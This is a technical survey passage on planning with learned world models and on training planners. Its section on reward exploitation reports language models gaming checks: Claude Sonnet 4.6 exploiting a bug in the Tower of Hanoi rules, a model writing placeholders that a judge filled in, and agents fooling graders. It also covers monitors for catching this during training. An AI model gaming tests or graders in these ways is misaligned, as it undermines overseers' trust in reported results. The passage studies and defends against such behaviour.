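The agent discards the 20% of trajectories with the highest E, then chooses the remaining one with the highest J − λE, where J is the estimated value. The standard settings are K = 10 and λ = 0.1. Suppose a route through the wall has J = 9 and E = 30, a longer route around it has J = 8 and E = 2, and both pass the filter. Their scores are 6 and 7.8, so the agent goes around the wall.

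Lu and colleagues tested whether E detects impossible movements by shuffling the actions in short stretches of real recordings. E rose sharply in exactly those stretches. The effect on performance was smaller but fairly consistent. The scores below are normalised, with 500 test episodes per task.

| Tasks | Value model alone | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| locomotion | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| kitchen manipulation | 81.8 | 85.6 |
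| mazes with a four-legged robot | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| mazes with a point | 161.6 | 163.1 |
| all 18 tasks | 95.6 | 97.7 |

The gain in the point mazes could be due to chance. SAGE added 6.8% to the planning time. Checking 20 steps or more could make results worse, because the predictor's errors build up and it starts to penalise good plans. SAGE's predictor doesn't need rewards, but the value model does, so the complete system still needs labels.

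### When to use a learned model

The four blocks don't need a learned model, because a program with the rules already predicts every action perfectly, and neither does any other environment with an accurate, fast simulator. A learned model makes sense if real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous and recordings of ordinary activity, even poor ones, already exist. The case for one is stronger if the goals or surroundings change often, since a policy might need retraining while a planner only needs a new photograph.

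If the job is always the same and there is plenty of good data, a policy is simpler than planning and usually faster. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, or nearly five minutes for the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task. Plan2Explore avoids this delay by training a policy inside the model, but that policy can exploit the model's errors just as a search can.

The choice also depends on whether the agent can recover from a bad action. A robot that misses a cup can look again and replan, so an imperfect model is often good enough. An agent that sends payments or deletes files may be unable to undo a mistake, so it is safer to use the model to propose plans and have an executable check or a person approve them before the agent acts.

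## How reward exploitation arises and how to prevent it

A search inside a world model tends to return plans whose results the model overestimates, because those plans look best. With any reward, training similarly favors rollouts that are scored too highly. If one rollout in a thousand gets a high score because of a fault in the scoring, GRPO makes similar rollouts more likely, so more rollouts exploit the fault in the next round. This can happen without the policy understanding the fault, although some language models do understand it.

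An agent can earn reward without planning well if an executable check accepts illegal plans, a vote selects a shared mistake, or a grader rewards empty text. In self-play, the proposer can also earn reward for tasks that teach the solver nothing.

### A loose rule in the Tower of Hanoi

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted faults in text games to measure how often language models would use them. One game was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With the planted fault, the game no longer enforced the rule about disc size, and the agent could read the game's source code. In one recorded attempt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the bug and said it would use it to finish in far fewer moves.

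A legal solution for n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If larger discs can be placed on smaller ones, the player can move all the smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and put the others back on top, which takes only 2n − 1 moves.

| Discs | Shortest legal plan | Plan that uses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 |

Exploiting the fault therefore saves far more moves on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Knowing the minimum length also helps expose the fault, since a plan that reaches the goal with seven discs in 13 moves must be illegal.

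### Placeholders that the grader filled in

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. A larger language model judged each idea. It received the research question, the idea and the abstract of a real paper on that question, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method.

The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. By then the model had stopped proposing ideas and was writing placeholders such as "your answer here". The judge could see the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning and then found that this idea matched the abstract well.

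Salimi and colleagues found the exploit by reading samples that had earned a reward of 1, and then changed the judge. They compared judges on 177 cases, including exploits from earlier runs, that seven experts had labelled. When a single model judged each case, 85% of the ideas it accepted were real matches. In the final version, two models debate and a third decides. This version accepted no false matches, but it recognised only 30% of the real ones, compared with 49% for the single judge.

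The perfect precision is less certain than it looks. The reported figures imply that the final judge accepted only about 17 ideas per run, and even if all 17 were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%. The researchers had also tried more than fifty prompts and refined them on the same cases.

The single judge has the higher Youden's index, about 0.45 against 0.30. But the index treats every error as random, and a policy can learn to trigger wrong acceptances. A stricter judge is therefore a reasonable choice if it still accepts enough ideas to train on.

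*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for language-model agents, describes another exploit of a grader. During training on search tasks, an agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its answers, until the grading model accepted wrong answers. Adding a check on the answer's style solved the problem.

### Tasks that were difficult but useless

In formal mathematics, the program Lean checks each proof exactly, so the solver has no vote or grader to exploit. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that self-play can still go wrong there. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements. For each unsolved one, a proposer wrote a simpler, related statement for the solver to practise on. The proposer's reward was 1 − s, where s was the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded, but it was zero for statements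 that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30% in the batch.

With this reward alone, the proposer increasingly wrote long conclusions joined by "or". These eventually made up over 80% of its statements, compared with less than 10% of the target statements, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. To prove "P or Q or R", the solver only has to prove one part, so the others add difficulty but little worth learning. For the four blocks, a similar goal would be "A on B, or C on D and D on C, or B on C and C on B", where only the first part is possible.

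The remedy is a third role, the Guide, played by a fixed copy of the original model. It gives each statement the score

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

A proposed statement's score depends on its relevance to the unsolved statement (0 to 5), its complexity (0 to 4) and its redundancy, which is 1 if it has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero. A statement with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy gets 6 out of 8. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward, so a difficult but irrelevant statement earns little.

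Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to their results and estimated that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the target statements with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in the estimates, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Freezing the proposer prevented drift but gave a worse result than training it without the Guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of statement the frozen proposer produced. Removing both the Guide and the unsolved statement from the proposer's prompt gave the worst result, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. Showing the proposer the unsolved statement therefore seems to have mattered more than the Guide.

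The drift became visible only after about 4 million generated attempts, so a short trial run could easily have missed it.

### A vote with and without a data gate

Votes can fail even on tasks that people wrote, as when Rahman and colleagues' model learned to answer 0 to every science question. In self-play, bad tasks can make this failure more likely. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a data gate prevents it.

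One 4-billion-parameter model proposed tasks by writing a short Python program and an input, then solved them by predicting what the program would print. The gate ran each program twice and admitted the task to the training pool only if both runs worked and gave the same output. With the gate off, every response in a readable format entered the pool.

The solver was given one of two rewards. The true reward was 1 if its answer matched Python's output and 0 otherwise. The agreement reward was the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

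Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small artificial language in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer. The table shows accuracy after training. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | true | true | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | true | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
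| on | own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| off | true | true | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| off | own claim | true | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | true | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| off | own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the model learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it. The gains on the small language are less certain because a test of 150 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points.

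Ambiguous tasks are a problem for the agreement reward because the solver can earn a reward of 1 by always giving the same default answer. On a well-defined task, the solver has to work out the answer, and its mistakes vary. If ten of 16 attempts are right and the other six all differ, the average reward is 0.41. GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so it doesn't directly favour the ambiguous task. But while attempts at the ambiguous task still differ, GRPO reinforces the default answer. The solver can then start giving default answers on well-defined tasks too, because the same network answers both. In the Python runs with an agreement reward and no gate, the average reward exceeded the true accuracy by almost 1 within about 200 steps.

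True rewards failed on Python for another reason. A program that prints a set of words can print them in a different order each time it runs, so the recorded output is only one of several possible answers. A solver that gives a different one gets no reward. As programs like this filled the pool, the reward became uninformative. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but only partly explains why it fell so far below its starting level.

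In the small language, the recorded answer is always the only correct one, so true rewards couldn't become misleading in this way. The language therefore provided part of the protection that the gate is meant to provide. These two runs avoided collapse, but their scores stayed near the untrained score, so it isn't clear that they learned anything.

Oddly, without a gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the truth. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver reaches a consensus sooner, and the agreement reward does not ensure that the consensus is correct. This is plausible but does not fit well with their other explanation, that ambiguous tasks make agreement easiest. The comparison also appears to rest on one run of each kind, and the timing of a collapse can vary a lot between runs.

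### What happens when the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of rejected tasks through the gate. They used agreement as the solver's reward and measured difficulty by the proposer's own claims. When 5% of rejected tasks got through, the gap between reward and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% got through, but only 0.004 at 40%.

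Averaging in other kinds of test hid the collapse. At a leak of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. Comparing it with the 0.619 reached by the strict gate would have revealed the problem earlier.

Rad and colleagues' theory of noisy rewards on fixed tasks predicts that learning reverses only when Youden's index falls below zero. If we treat the gate as a check on tasks, its index is still 0.6 at a leak of 40%. Self-play can fail well before the index reaches zero because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next.

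Even a small leak may be risky. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. At step 500, the run's accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. This result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where a 5% leak was harmless, and suggests that single runs are a poor guide to how much leakage is safe.

The strict gate also limits the supply of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the tasks already there. Loosening the gate didn't fix this, and Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside instead.

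### Filters or better rewards

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than reward design. Their Python results are striking, but the claim is too broad.

The gate uses information from Python, so this isn't really a comparison between filtering and using the truth. Anyone who can run such a gate can usually also give the solver true rewards with little extra effort. With the gate on, true rewards for both roles gave the best Python score, 0.71 against 0.67, although that difference could be due to chance.

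The proposer's reward also had a weakness. Pu and colleagues give the maximum reward to tasks that the solver always fails, whereas Absolute Zero gives them none. A better rule might have delayed the collapse, but it probably wouldn't have made the gate unnecessary. For example, if a program prints one of two outputs at random, a solver that always predicts the same one is right half the time, so the task looks ideally difficult.

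Filtering tasks also can't guarantee stable training under a majority vote. He et al. saw accuracy decline during training on ordinary mathematics problems, where there were no invented tasks to filter. In Bailey et al.'s experiments, the proposer still needed a reward for relevance even though the statements were formal and Lean checked every proof. Filtering the research questions wouldn't have stopped the placeholder exploit either, because the fault was in the judge.

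The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* interprets the result differently and treats collapse as the default if either the gate or the link between reward and truth fails. This is safer advice than relying on the gate alone, but it goes further than the evidence supports, since the gated runs with agreement rewards did learn. The survey also mentions systems in which groups of models evaluate each other instead of themselves. This could correct a false consensus within one group, but not a mistake that all the groups share.

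The evidence is indirect for planning, because predicting what a short program prints is quite different from writing a long plan, and a planning task can be faulty in more ways. Replaying the proposer's actions can't show that the written instruction describes the goal, or that the task is worth practising. A gate is still the sensible place to start, because it takes little compute and removes tasks that no reward can score properly.

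### Harder tasks draw more exploitation

Roth and colleagues tested five language models on the Tower of Hanoi, a sliding-tile puzzle and the word game Wordle, each at five levels of difficulty. Each game contained a fault in its rules and a hidden file with the solution. For most models and games, the share of attempts that used the fault or the file rose steadily with difficulty. Telling the models not to cheat reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Each combination had only ten attempts, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single figure.

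These models had finished training before they were tested, but a similar pattern appears during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming tasks whose check it could bypass. On hard tasks, where the model initially succeeded 20% of the time, all ten runs ended in exploitation. On an easier mix of tasks, where it initially succeeded 49% of the time, 60% of runs ended in exploitation, which began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier mix made little difference, so the easier tasks apparently prevented exploitation in some runs rather than just delaying it.

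Reward exploitation may arise more easily when honest solutions are rare, because GRPO then gives an exploit a larger advantage. Suppose one of eight rollouts exploits the check and the other seven fail. The exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and is the only behaviour that training reinforces. If four of the other rollouts solve the task honestly, the exploit's advantage falls to +0.77, the same as each honest solution's.

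*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks and found that starting with easy tasks and ending with hard ones made exploitation worse. Exploitation also began sooner with more rollouts per task, possibly because they make a rare exploit easier to find. If an exploit occurs in 0.5% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains it about 8% of the time and a group of 64 about 27%. Larger groups also produce more honest solutions, so there is a trade-off. Mixing easy and hard tasks throughout training looks safer than saving the hard ones for last.

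### Catching exploitation during training

Before training starts, it is worth setting aside a few hundred tasks whose results a reliable program or a person can check. They should be the same kind of task that the policy trains on, because a broad average can hide a collapse. With 200 tasks, a measured success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about six points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline. The remaining steps are:

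1. Rerun every invented task from a fresh start before admitting it. Two runs are a bare minimum, since a task with two equally likely outcomes passes that test half the time. With five runs, it passes only 6% of the time.
2. At regular intervals, plot the average reward minus the true accuracy for the same training attempts. If the reward averages 0.80 and a reliable check accepts 55% of the attempts, the gap is 0.25. The change matters more than the level, because the gap was 0.16 even in Pu and colleagues' healthy run.
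3. Read the 20 or so highest-scoring attempts at each interval, along with the tasks that earned the proposer most. Sudden improvements deserve particular attention.
4. Write down in advance which signs will stop the run.

If the reward already comes from an executable check, step 2 needs a stricter one. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained programming agents on an ordinary check and used a strict one only for measurement. In some runs, the pass rate on the ordinary check rose while the pass rate on the strict check stayed near zero. A strict check can reject good work for reasons unrelated to exploitation, so they counted a program as exploitation only if it failed the strict check and contained a known trick. The strict check should stay out of the reward, or the policy may learn to exploit it too.

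Hu and colleagues also found that when a trained agent's written plans contained exploits, other agents would carry them out. Plans from a suspect run therefore shouldn't be used as examples for another model until they have passed the strict check.

Reasonable signs for stopping would be:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| reward jumps, true accuracy doesn't | a fault in the check or grader | find it in the top samples and repair it |
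| attempts agree more, true accuracy falls | a false consensus | replace the vote or fix its targets |
| the gap grows after new tasks arrive | ambiguous tasks in the pool | rerun the pool and tighten the gate |
| tasks grow longer, progress on real goals stalls | a drifting proposer | reward relevance or freeze the proposer |
| almost no new tasks pass the gate | an exhausted proposer | add outside tasks |

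Deng and colleagues define the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half the rollouts exploit the reward. This threshold is useful for comparing runs but too late for an alarm, and a much lower one makes sense if the exploit is already known. Training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, unless the proposer has merely run out of tasks. Fixing the scoring and continuing with the current policy may not be enough, because GRPO can't correct a wrong answer that the policy gives in every rollout.

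## Overfitting to narrow tasks

A policy can also overfit without exploiting the reward. If the training tasks are all of a few kinds, the policy may master those and fail on others that need the same skill. Checks for reward exploitation don't detect this, because the plans for the training tasks do work.

A test can reveal it, depending on how the test tasks differ from the training tasks. For a policy that has practised on four blocks, they might differ like this:

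| Difference | Example | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| new instance | the same blocks in another starting arrangement | more than a memorised list of plans |
| harder instance | twenty blocks | applying the rules for longer without a slip |
| rewording | "pick up A" becomes "a_0 o_3" | using the rules as written, without familiar names |
| new domain | an elevator that takes passengers to their floors | planning from rules that never came up in training |

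A planning agent's accuracy can decline fairly gently on harder instances of a domain it was trained on, but it can fall much more on new domains. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained T5, a small language model, on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested it on sizes 8 to 10. On the block puzzle, accuracy fell gradually, and most failures were loops in which the model returned to an earlier state.

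### From 82.9% to zero

Belcamino and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to plan, using 40,000 plans made by a solver. The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from its ten training domains, but it solved none of the 500 problems from two new domains, Rover and Briefcase (250 each).

The failed plans had correct syntax and applied actions to the right kinds of object, and few actions broke a precondition. But the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal, as when an agent keeps picking up B and putting it down. The model had apparently learned to read action definitions, but not to choose actions that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

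With no successes in 250 attempts, the true success rate in each domain is probably below about 1.2%. An unlucky choice of test problems therefore can't explain the result, but a second training run might have turned out differently.

### Renamed symbols and a shorter format

To find out what the model relied on, Belcamino and colleagues trained three variants. For one, they replaced every name with a meaningless symbol, such as a_0 for an action or o_7 for an object. The symbols were consistent within a problem but changed between problems. They began training with ordinary names and gradually increased the share of renamed problems to 100%.

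Another variant kept the names but wrote each step of the plan in a shorter format. The line "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2)" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2", and a program restored the full format before VAL checked the plan. The third variant used the shorter format and added training on VAL's verdicts.

The table shows the percentage of valid plans, with each variant tested in the form it had trained on.

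| Domain | Original | Renamed | Short format | Short format, then VAL rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
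| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Average | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the lower averages that the model depends heavily on names and formatting. But each drop comes mostly from one domain. Renaming lowers the average only from 81.2% to 79.3% when Maintenance is excluded, and the short format lowers it only from 82.1% to 79.8% when Blocksworld is excluded. Blocksworld scores also vary widely during training. The original model scored 96% after one pass through the data, 50% after two and 90% after three, so the 4% on Blocksworld may partly reflect training having stopped at an unlucky point.

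The collapse on Maintenance is more striking, but it has two possible causes. The symbols had no meaning, and they changed from problem to problem, so the model could no longer learn what a particular action does. Training with one fixed set of meaningless names would separate these causes.

Renaming didn't help with Rover and Briefcase either. A model trained without meaningful names can't depend on them, so dependence on names can't be the only reason for the failure on new domains.

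### VAL's verdicts as the reward

The third variant started from a short-format model that had made one pass through the reference plans and produced valid plans 51.9% of the time. GRPO then compared three rollouts per problem, with these rewards:

| VAL's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| valid plan that reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| executable plan that doesn't reach the goal | +0.1 |
| an action with an unmet precondition | −0.1 |
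| syntax error or other failure | 0 |

With VAL rewards, the model no longer had to match a reference plan. It reached about 80% valid plans after half a pass through the problems and finished the pass at 78.1%. Its performance on Blocksworld recovered from 4% to 92%. One pass with VAL rewards took about five times as long as a pass of imitation.

The success rate on the new domains stayed at zero. VAL can check plans in any domain, but here it checked only plans from the original ten. A general planning method and a separate trick for each domain earn the same reward if both produce valid plans in those ten, so the reward does not favour the general method.

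The small rewards can also reinforce plans that don't reach the goal. If one rollout takes only legal actions but misses the goal, and the other two break a precondition, the first gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as a valid plan would get in its place. This may encourage loops, but it can't be their main cause, because the model without VAL rewards also produced them.

This experiment doesn't quite test training without reference plans, because the model had already been trained to imitate them for one pass and could have kept habits from that training. A cleaner test would start from the model's own successful attempts, or from a stronger general model that sometimes succeeds unaided.

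### How larger models cope

The 0% result comes from testing one small model on two new domains. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that transfer may need a larger model or many more training domains.

How much a model overfits can also depend on what it has to learn. *Training the Orchestrator* held out four of eleven domains, and the success rate on them was within about five to eight percentage points of the rate on trained domains. Its model only chooses which program should repair a PDDL description next, a skill that transfers more easily than writing the plan. Similarly, a learned model of walls transferred to new mazes, while most policies didn't.

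The strongest general models show no comparable collapse when names change. Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in their 360 tasks with random strings and gave each model one attempt per task, without tools. The figures are the number of tasks solved.

| Planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
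| best classical solver | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Recognising the disguised domains doesn't seem to explain Gemini's smaller loss. Its reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, but it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised.

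On easier problems, the remaining gap can almost disappear. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of tasks, two of which used disguised names. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its results varied much more between sets.

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) found that two reasoning models from 2025 had more trouble planning with misleading names than with meaningless ones. When asked to work out what the names meant, the models usually could, and they then planned well with the translated names. Asking for a translation first is therefore an easy remedy to try when a system's labels are confusing.

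None of this shows how well frontier models plan in new domains, because Corrêa and colleagues used domains from a public planning competition, which may have appeared in the models' training data under their usual names. The results do show that one shouldn't generalise from the small model's score of zero to all language models.

### Practice tasks that only look new

Anyone can count the domains in a fixed training set. A narrow range of tasks is harder to notice in self-play because the proposer keeps producing tasks with new wording.

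*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) studies this problem in R-Zero, the self-play system for mathematics questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, which leaves two loopholes. In what the paper calls the local diversity illusion, the questions in a batch differ from one another but repeat those of earlier rounds. In the surface diversity illusion, the wording differs but the reasoning is the same. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can return as one about vehicles and their wheels.

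GPT-4o measured repetition by comparing each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's training. But R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell over the same period, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied.

The remedy compares solutions instead of wording, and remembers earlier rounds:

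1. A language model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variable names. Another model turns the program into a vector.
2. A memory stores the vectors of usable questions from all previous rounds. The proposer pays a penalty for new questions that resemble them.
3. The solver practises on a mixture of new and old questions, with 30% from the memory, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

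If m is the highest cosine similarity between a new question and any stored one, and a is the average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

P = 0.5 · max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, a − 0.25).

The first term penalises near copies, and the second penalises questions of a kind that is already common. With m = 0.9 and a = 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The difficulty reward is at most 0.5, so even a question of ideal difficulty would lose half its reward. The system also uses the program vectors to penalise repetition within a batch.

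The following table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

After five rounds of R-Zero, the smaller model was almost back to its starting score, while R-Diverse was still producing gains. The 4B model's final score was 49.6 without the memory of old questions and 50.5 without the comparison of solutions, which measures skill. The memory therefore mattered at least as much as the comparison.

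The remedy is only partial, since GPT-4o still classified 53% of the last round's questions as repeats. The average also obscures a drop on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, where the 8B model scored 17.7 after three rounds but only 12.2 after five, below its untrained score of 16.7.

Li and colleagues tested only mathematics and reasoning, and they warn that program comparison may not suit tasks that are hard to formalise. For symbolic planning, the proposer's own action sequence is an obvious substitute, but the types of action are not enough. Consider three goals for the four blocks, all starting on the table:

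| Goal | Action types | Order of the two stacks |
|---|---|---|
| A on B, C on D | pick up, stack, pick up, stack | free |
| B on A, D on C | pick up, stack, pick up, stack | free |
| A on B, B on C | pick up, stack, pick up, stack | B onto C first |

The first two goals require the same skill with different blocks. The third also requires the agent to recognize that stacking A first would leave B stuck under it. A useful measure would therefore record both the actions a goal requires and which of them must come before others.

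### Learning to please one simulated user

An agent that books trips has to ask people what they want. It can't practise on thousands of real customers, so another language model usually plays the user. The destination and budget may change between conversations, but the same model plays every user.

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin et al., 2026) calls the resulting failure simulator collapse. A language model simulating a user tends to repeat its most typical behaviour, so the policy learns narrow strategies that work with that behaviour. Suppose half of real travellers state their budget when first asked, but the simulated traveller does so 95% of the time. A strategy that works only with travellers who do this succeeds 95% of the time in training and 50% in practice. A strategy that works 80% of the time with every traveller is much better in practice, but it succeeds less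 often in training, so the policy will learn the first one.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this pattern in agents that use tools. During training, the same model played the user at either a high sampling temperature or a low one, which makes its replies more uniform. Rewards rose faster and higher for the agent trained with the low-temperature user, but its real ability declined. The evaluation also used a different model as the user, a simple precaution for any agent of this kind.

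Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. In Verbalized Sampling, the simulator first writes a range of possible replies with their probabilities, and the program samples from these. In Co-Training, the policy trains with several simulators that also keep learning. With simulators not used in training, Verbalized Sampling raised the policy's success by up to 9% over training with a single simulator, and Co-Training raised it by up to 14%. A study with real users found similar gains.

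A single user simulator may be enough if its behaviour is varied. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour, then froze it. When tested with nine unseen user models, agents trained with this simulator did better in every case than agents trained with GPT-5.5, a much more general model. The nine user models were also simulations, so this is weaker evidence than a study with people.

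### Testing for narrowness and widening the training

The most important step is to set aside whole domains before training. Testing only on the ten training domains would not have shown Belcamino and colleagues any sign of overfitting. Closely related domains should all go in either the training set or the test set. If the policy trains on trucks that deliver parcels, a test with vans that deliver packages is nearly a new instance of the same domain. It also helps to use one group of held-out domains for choosing settings and another for the final test, because repeated tuning can overfit to the first group.

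The next step is to give the policy the same problems under different names and in a different format. A program applies the new names consistently to the rules and the problem, then translates the plan back for the checker. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* did this with 40 Blocksworld problems and Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| none | 67.5% |
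| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| all | 40.0% |

The shortest plans have the same length at every level, so the loss can't come from harder planning. But 40 problems are too few to interpret small differences between levels. It would be better to use a few hundred and count the problems that the policy solves under one set of names but not the other.

A strong model may recognise a renamed domain, so changing a rule is also worthwhile. In Blocksworld, letting the hand hold two blocks at once means a plan can legally begin with "pick up A, pick up C". A policy that plans from the written rules should be able to use this option, while one that has memorised Blocksworld may keep moving one block at a time. The checker needs only the new rules to verify either policy's plans.

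These tests detect narrowness but don't fix it. Training on a wider range of tasks is the more promising fix, although much of the evidence comes from fields other than planning. R-Diverse's results support measuring variety by the skills tasks require and comparing new tasks with all earlier ones. Adding tasks from other sources can also help, especially once a proposer produces few new tasks that pass the gate.

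Adding other kinds of tasks to training doesn't have to harm the original skill. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced half of 5,000 mathematics prompts with ordinary chat requests and scored all the responses with the same reward model. The trained model's score on a mathematics benchmark hardly changed, from 78.8 to 78.6, while its win rate on a conversation benchmark rose from 34.3% to 54.0%. The method still depends on human judgement, because it required a reward model trained on human preferences.

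Yin and colleagues also found that training in one field can improve performance in others. Training only on mathematics with checked answers raised a programming score from 58.5 to 82.9, and training on medical papers improved research plans in other fields. The base model may already have learned much of the programming skill in its earlier training. The small planner probably had no comparable skill in Rover to draw out, which is a reason to also test the untrained model on the held-out domains.

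How broadly a planner should be trained depends on its job. A planner for one warehouse needs to handle larger orders, new product names and occasional rule changes, so its test should include these. It doesn't need to operate a planetary rover, and training it on unrelated domains may waste compute.

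## Testing a planner without reference plans

Held-out domains and renamed problems show where a planner's success rate drops, but a success rate only counts the plans that work. It doesn't show whether a planner takes twice as many actions as necessary, or solves a hard problem but fails on an easier version of it. A thorough test therefore checks whether each plan works, how close it comes to the best possible plan, and whether the planner behaves sensibly across related problems. An executable check such as VAL answers the first question, but the other two are harder to answer because nobody knows the best plan.

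### Bracketing the best cost

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, avoided this difficulty by building Blocksworld problems whose minimum plan length follows from a formula. In the simpler problems, the goal is a single tower whose blocks all start in different towers. Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, found valid plans for about 58% of them. Its success rate was the same on harder problems, in which each starting tower contained two of the goal blocks, but the share of problems it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans for the harder problems were about 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

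Most problems have no such formula, but a lower bound on the best cost can often take its place. One way to get a lower bound is to relax the problem by removing some of its restrictions. Every plan for the real problem still works in the relaxed one, so the lowest cost in the relaxed problem can't be higher than the lowest cost in the real one.

A common relaxation assumes that actions never make facts false. Suppose B is on A, the other blocks are on the table, and the goal is "A on B".

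| Problem | Shortest plan | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| relaxed | unstack B from A, pick up A, stack A on B | 3 |
| real | unstack B from A, put down B, pick up A, stack A on B | 4 |

In the relaxed problem the hand still counts as empty while it holds B, so the agent never has to put B down. If L is a lower bound and U is the cost of any valid plan, then

L ≤ best cost ≤ U.

Here the shortest plan has 3 or 4 actions, so the four-action plan is at most a third longer than necessary. It is optimal, but the lower bound of 3 is too weak to prove that. For the usual four-block problem, the relaxed version needs four actions, so a four-action plan matches the bound and must be optimal.

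Finding the cheapest relaxed plan can itself be hard for large problems, so a formula for the domain may be more practical. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had a language model write such formulas for thirteen domains, along with proofs that Lean checked. For a formula h, each proof establishes two conditions:

- h(s) = 0 in every goal state s;
- h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) whenever an action of cost c leads from s to s′.

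Each action in a plan can therefore lower h by at most that action's cost, and h ends at zero. So the starting value of h can't exceed the plan's total cost.

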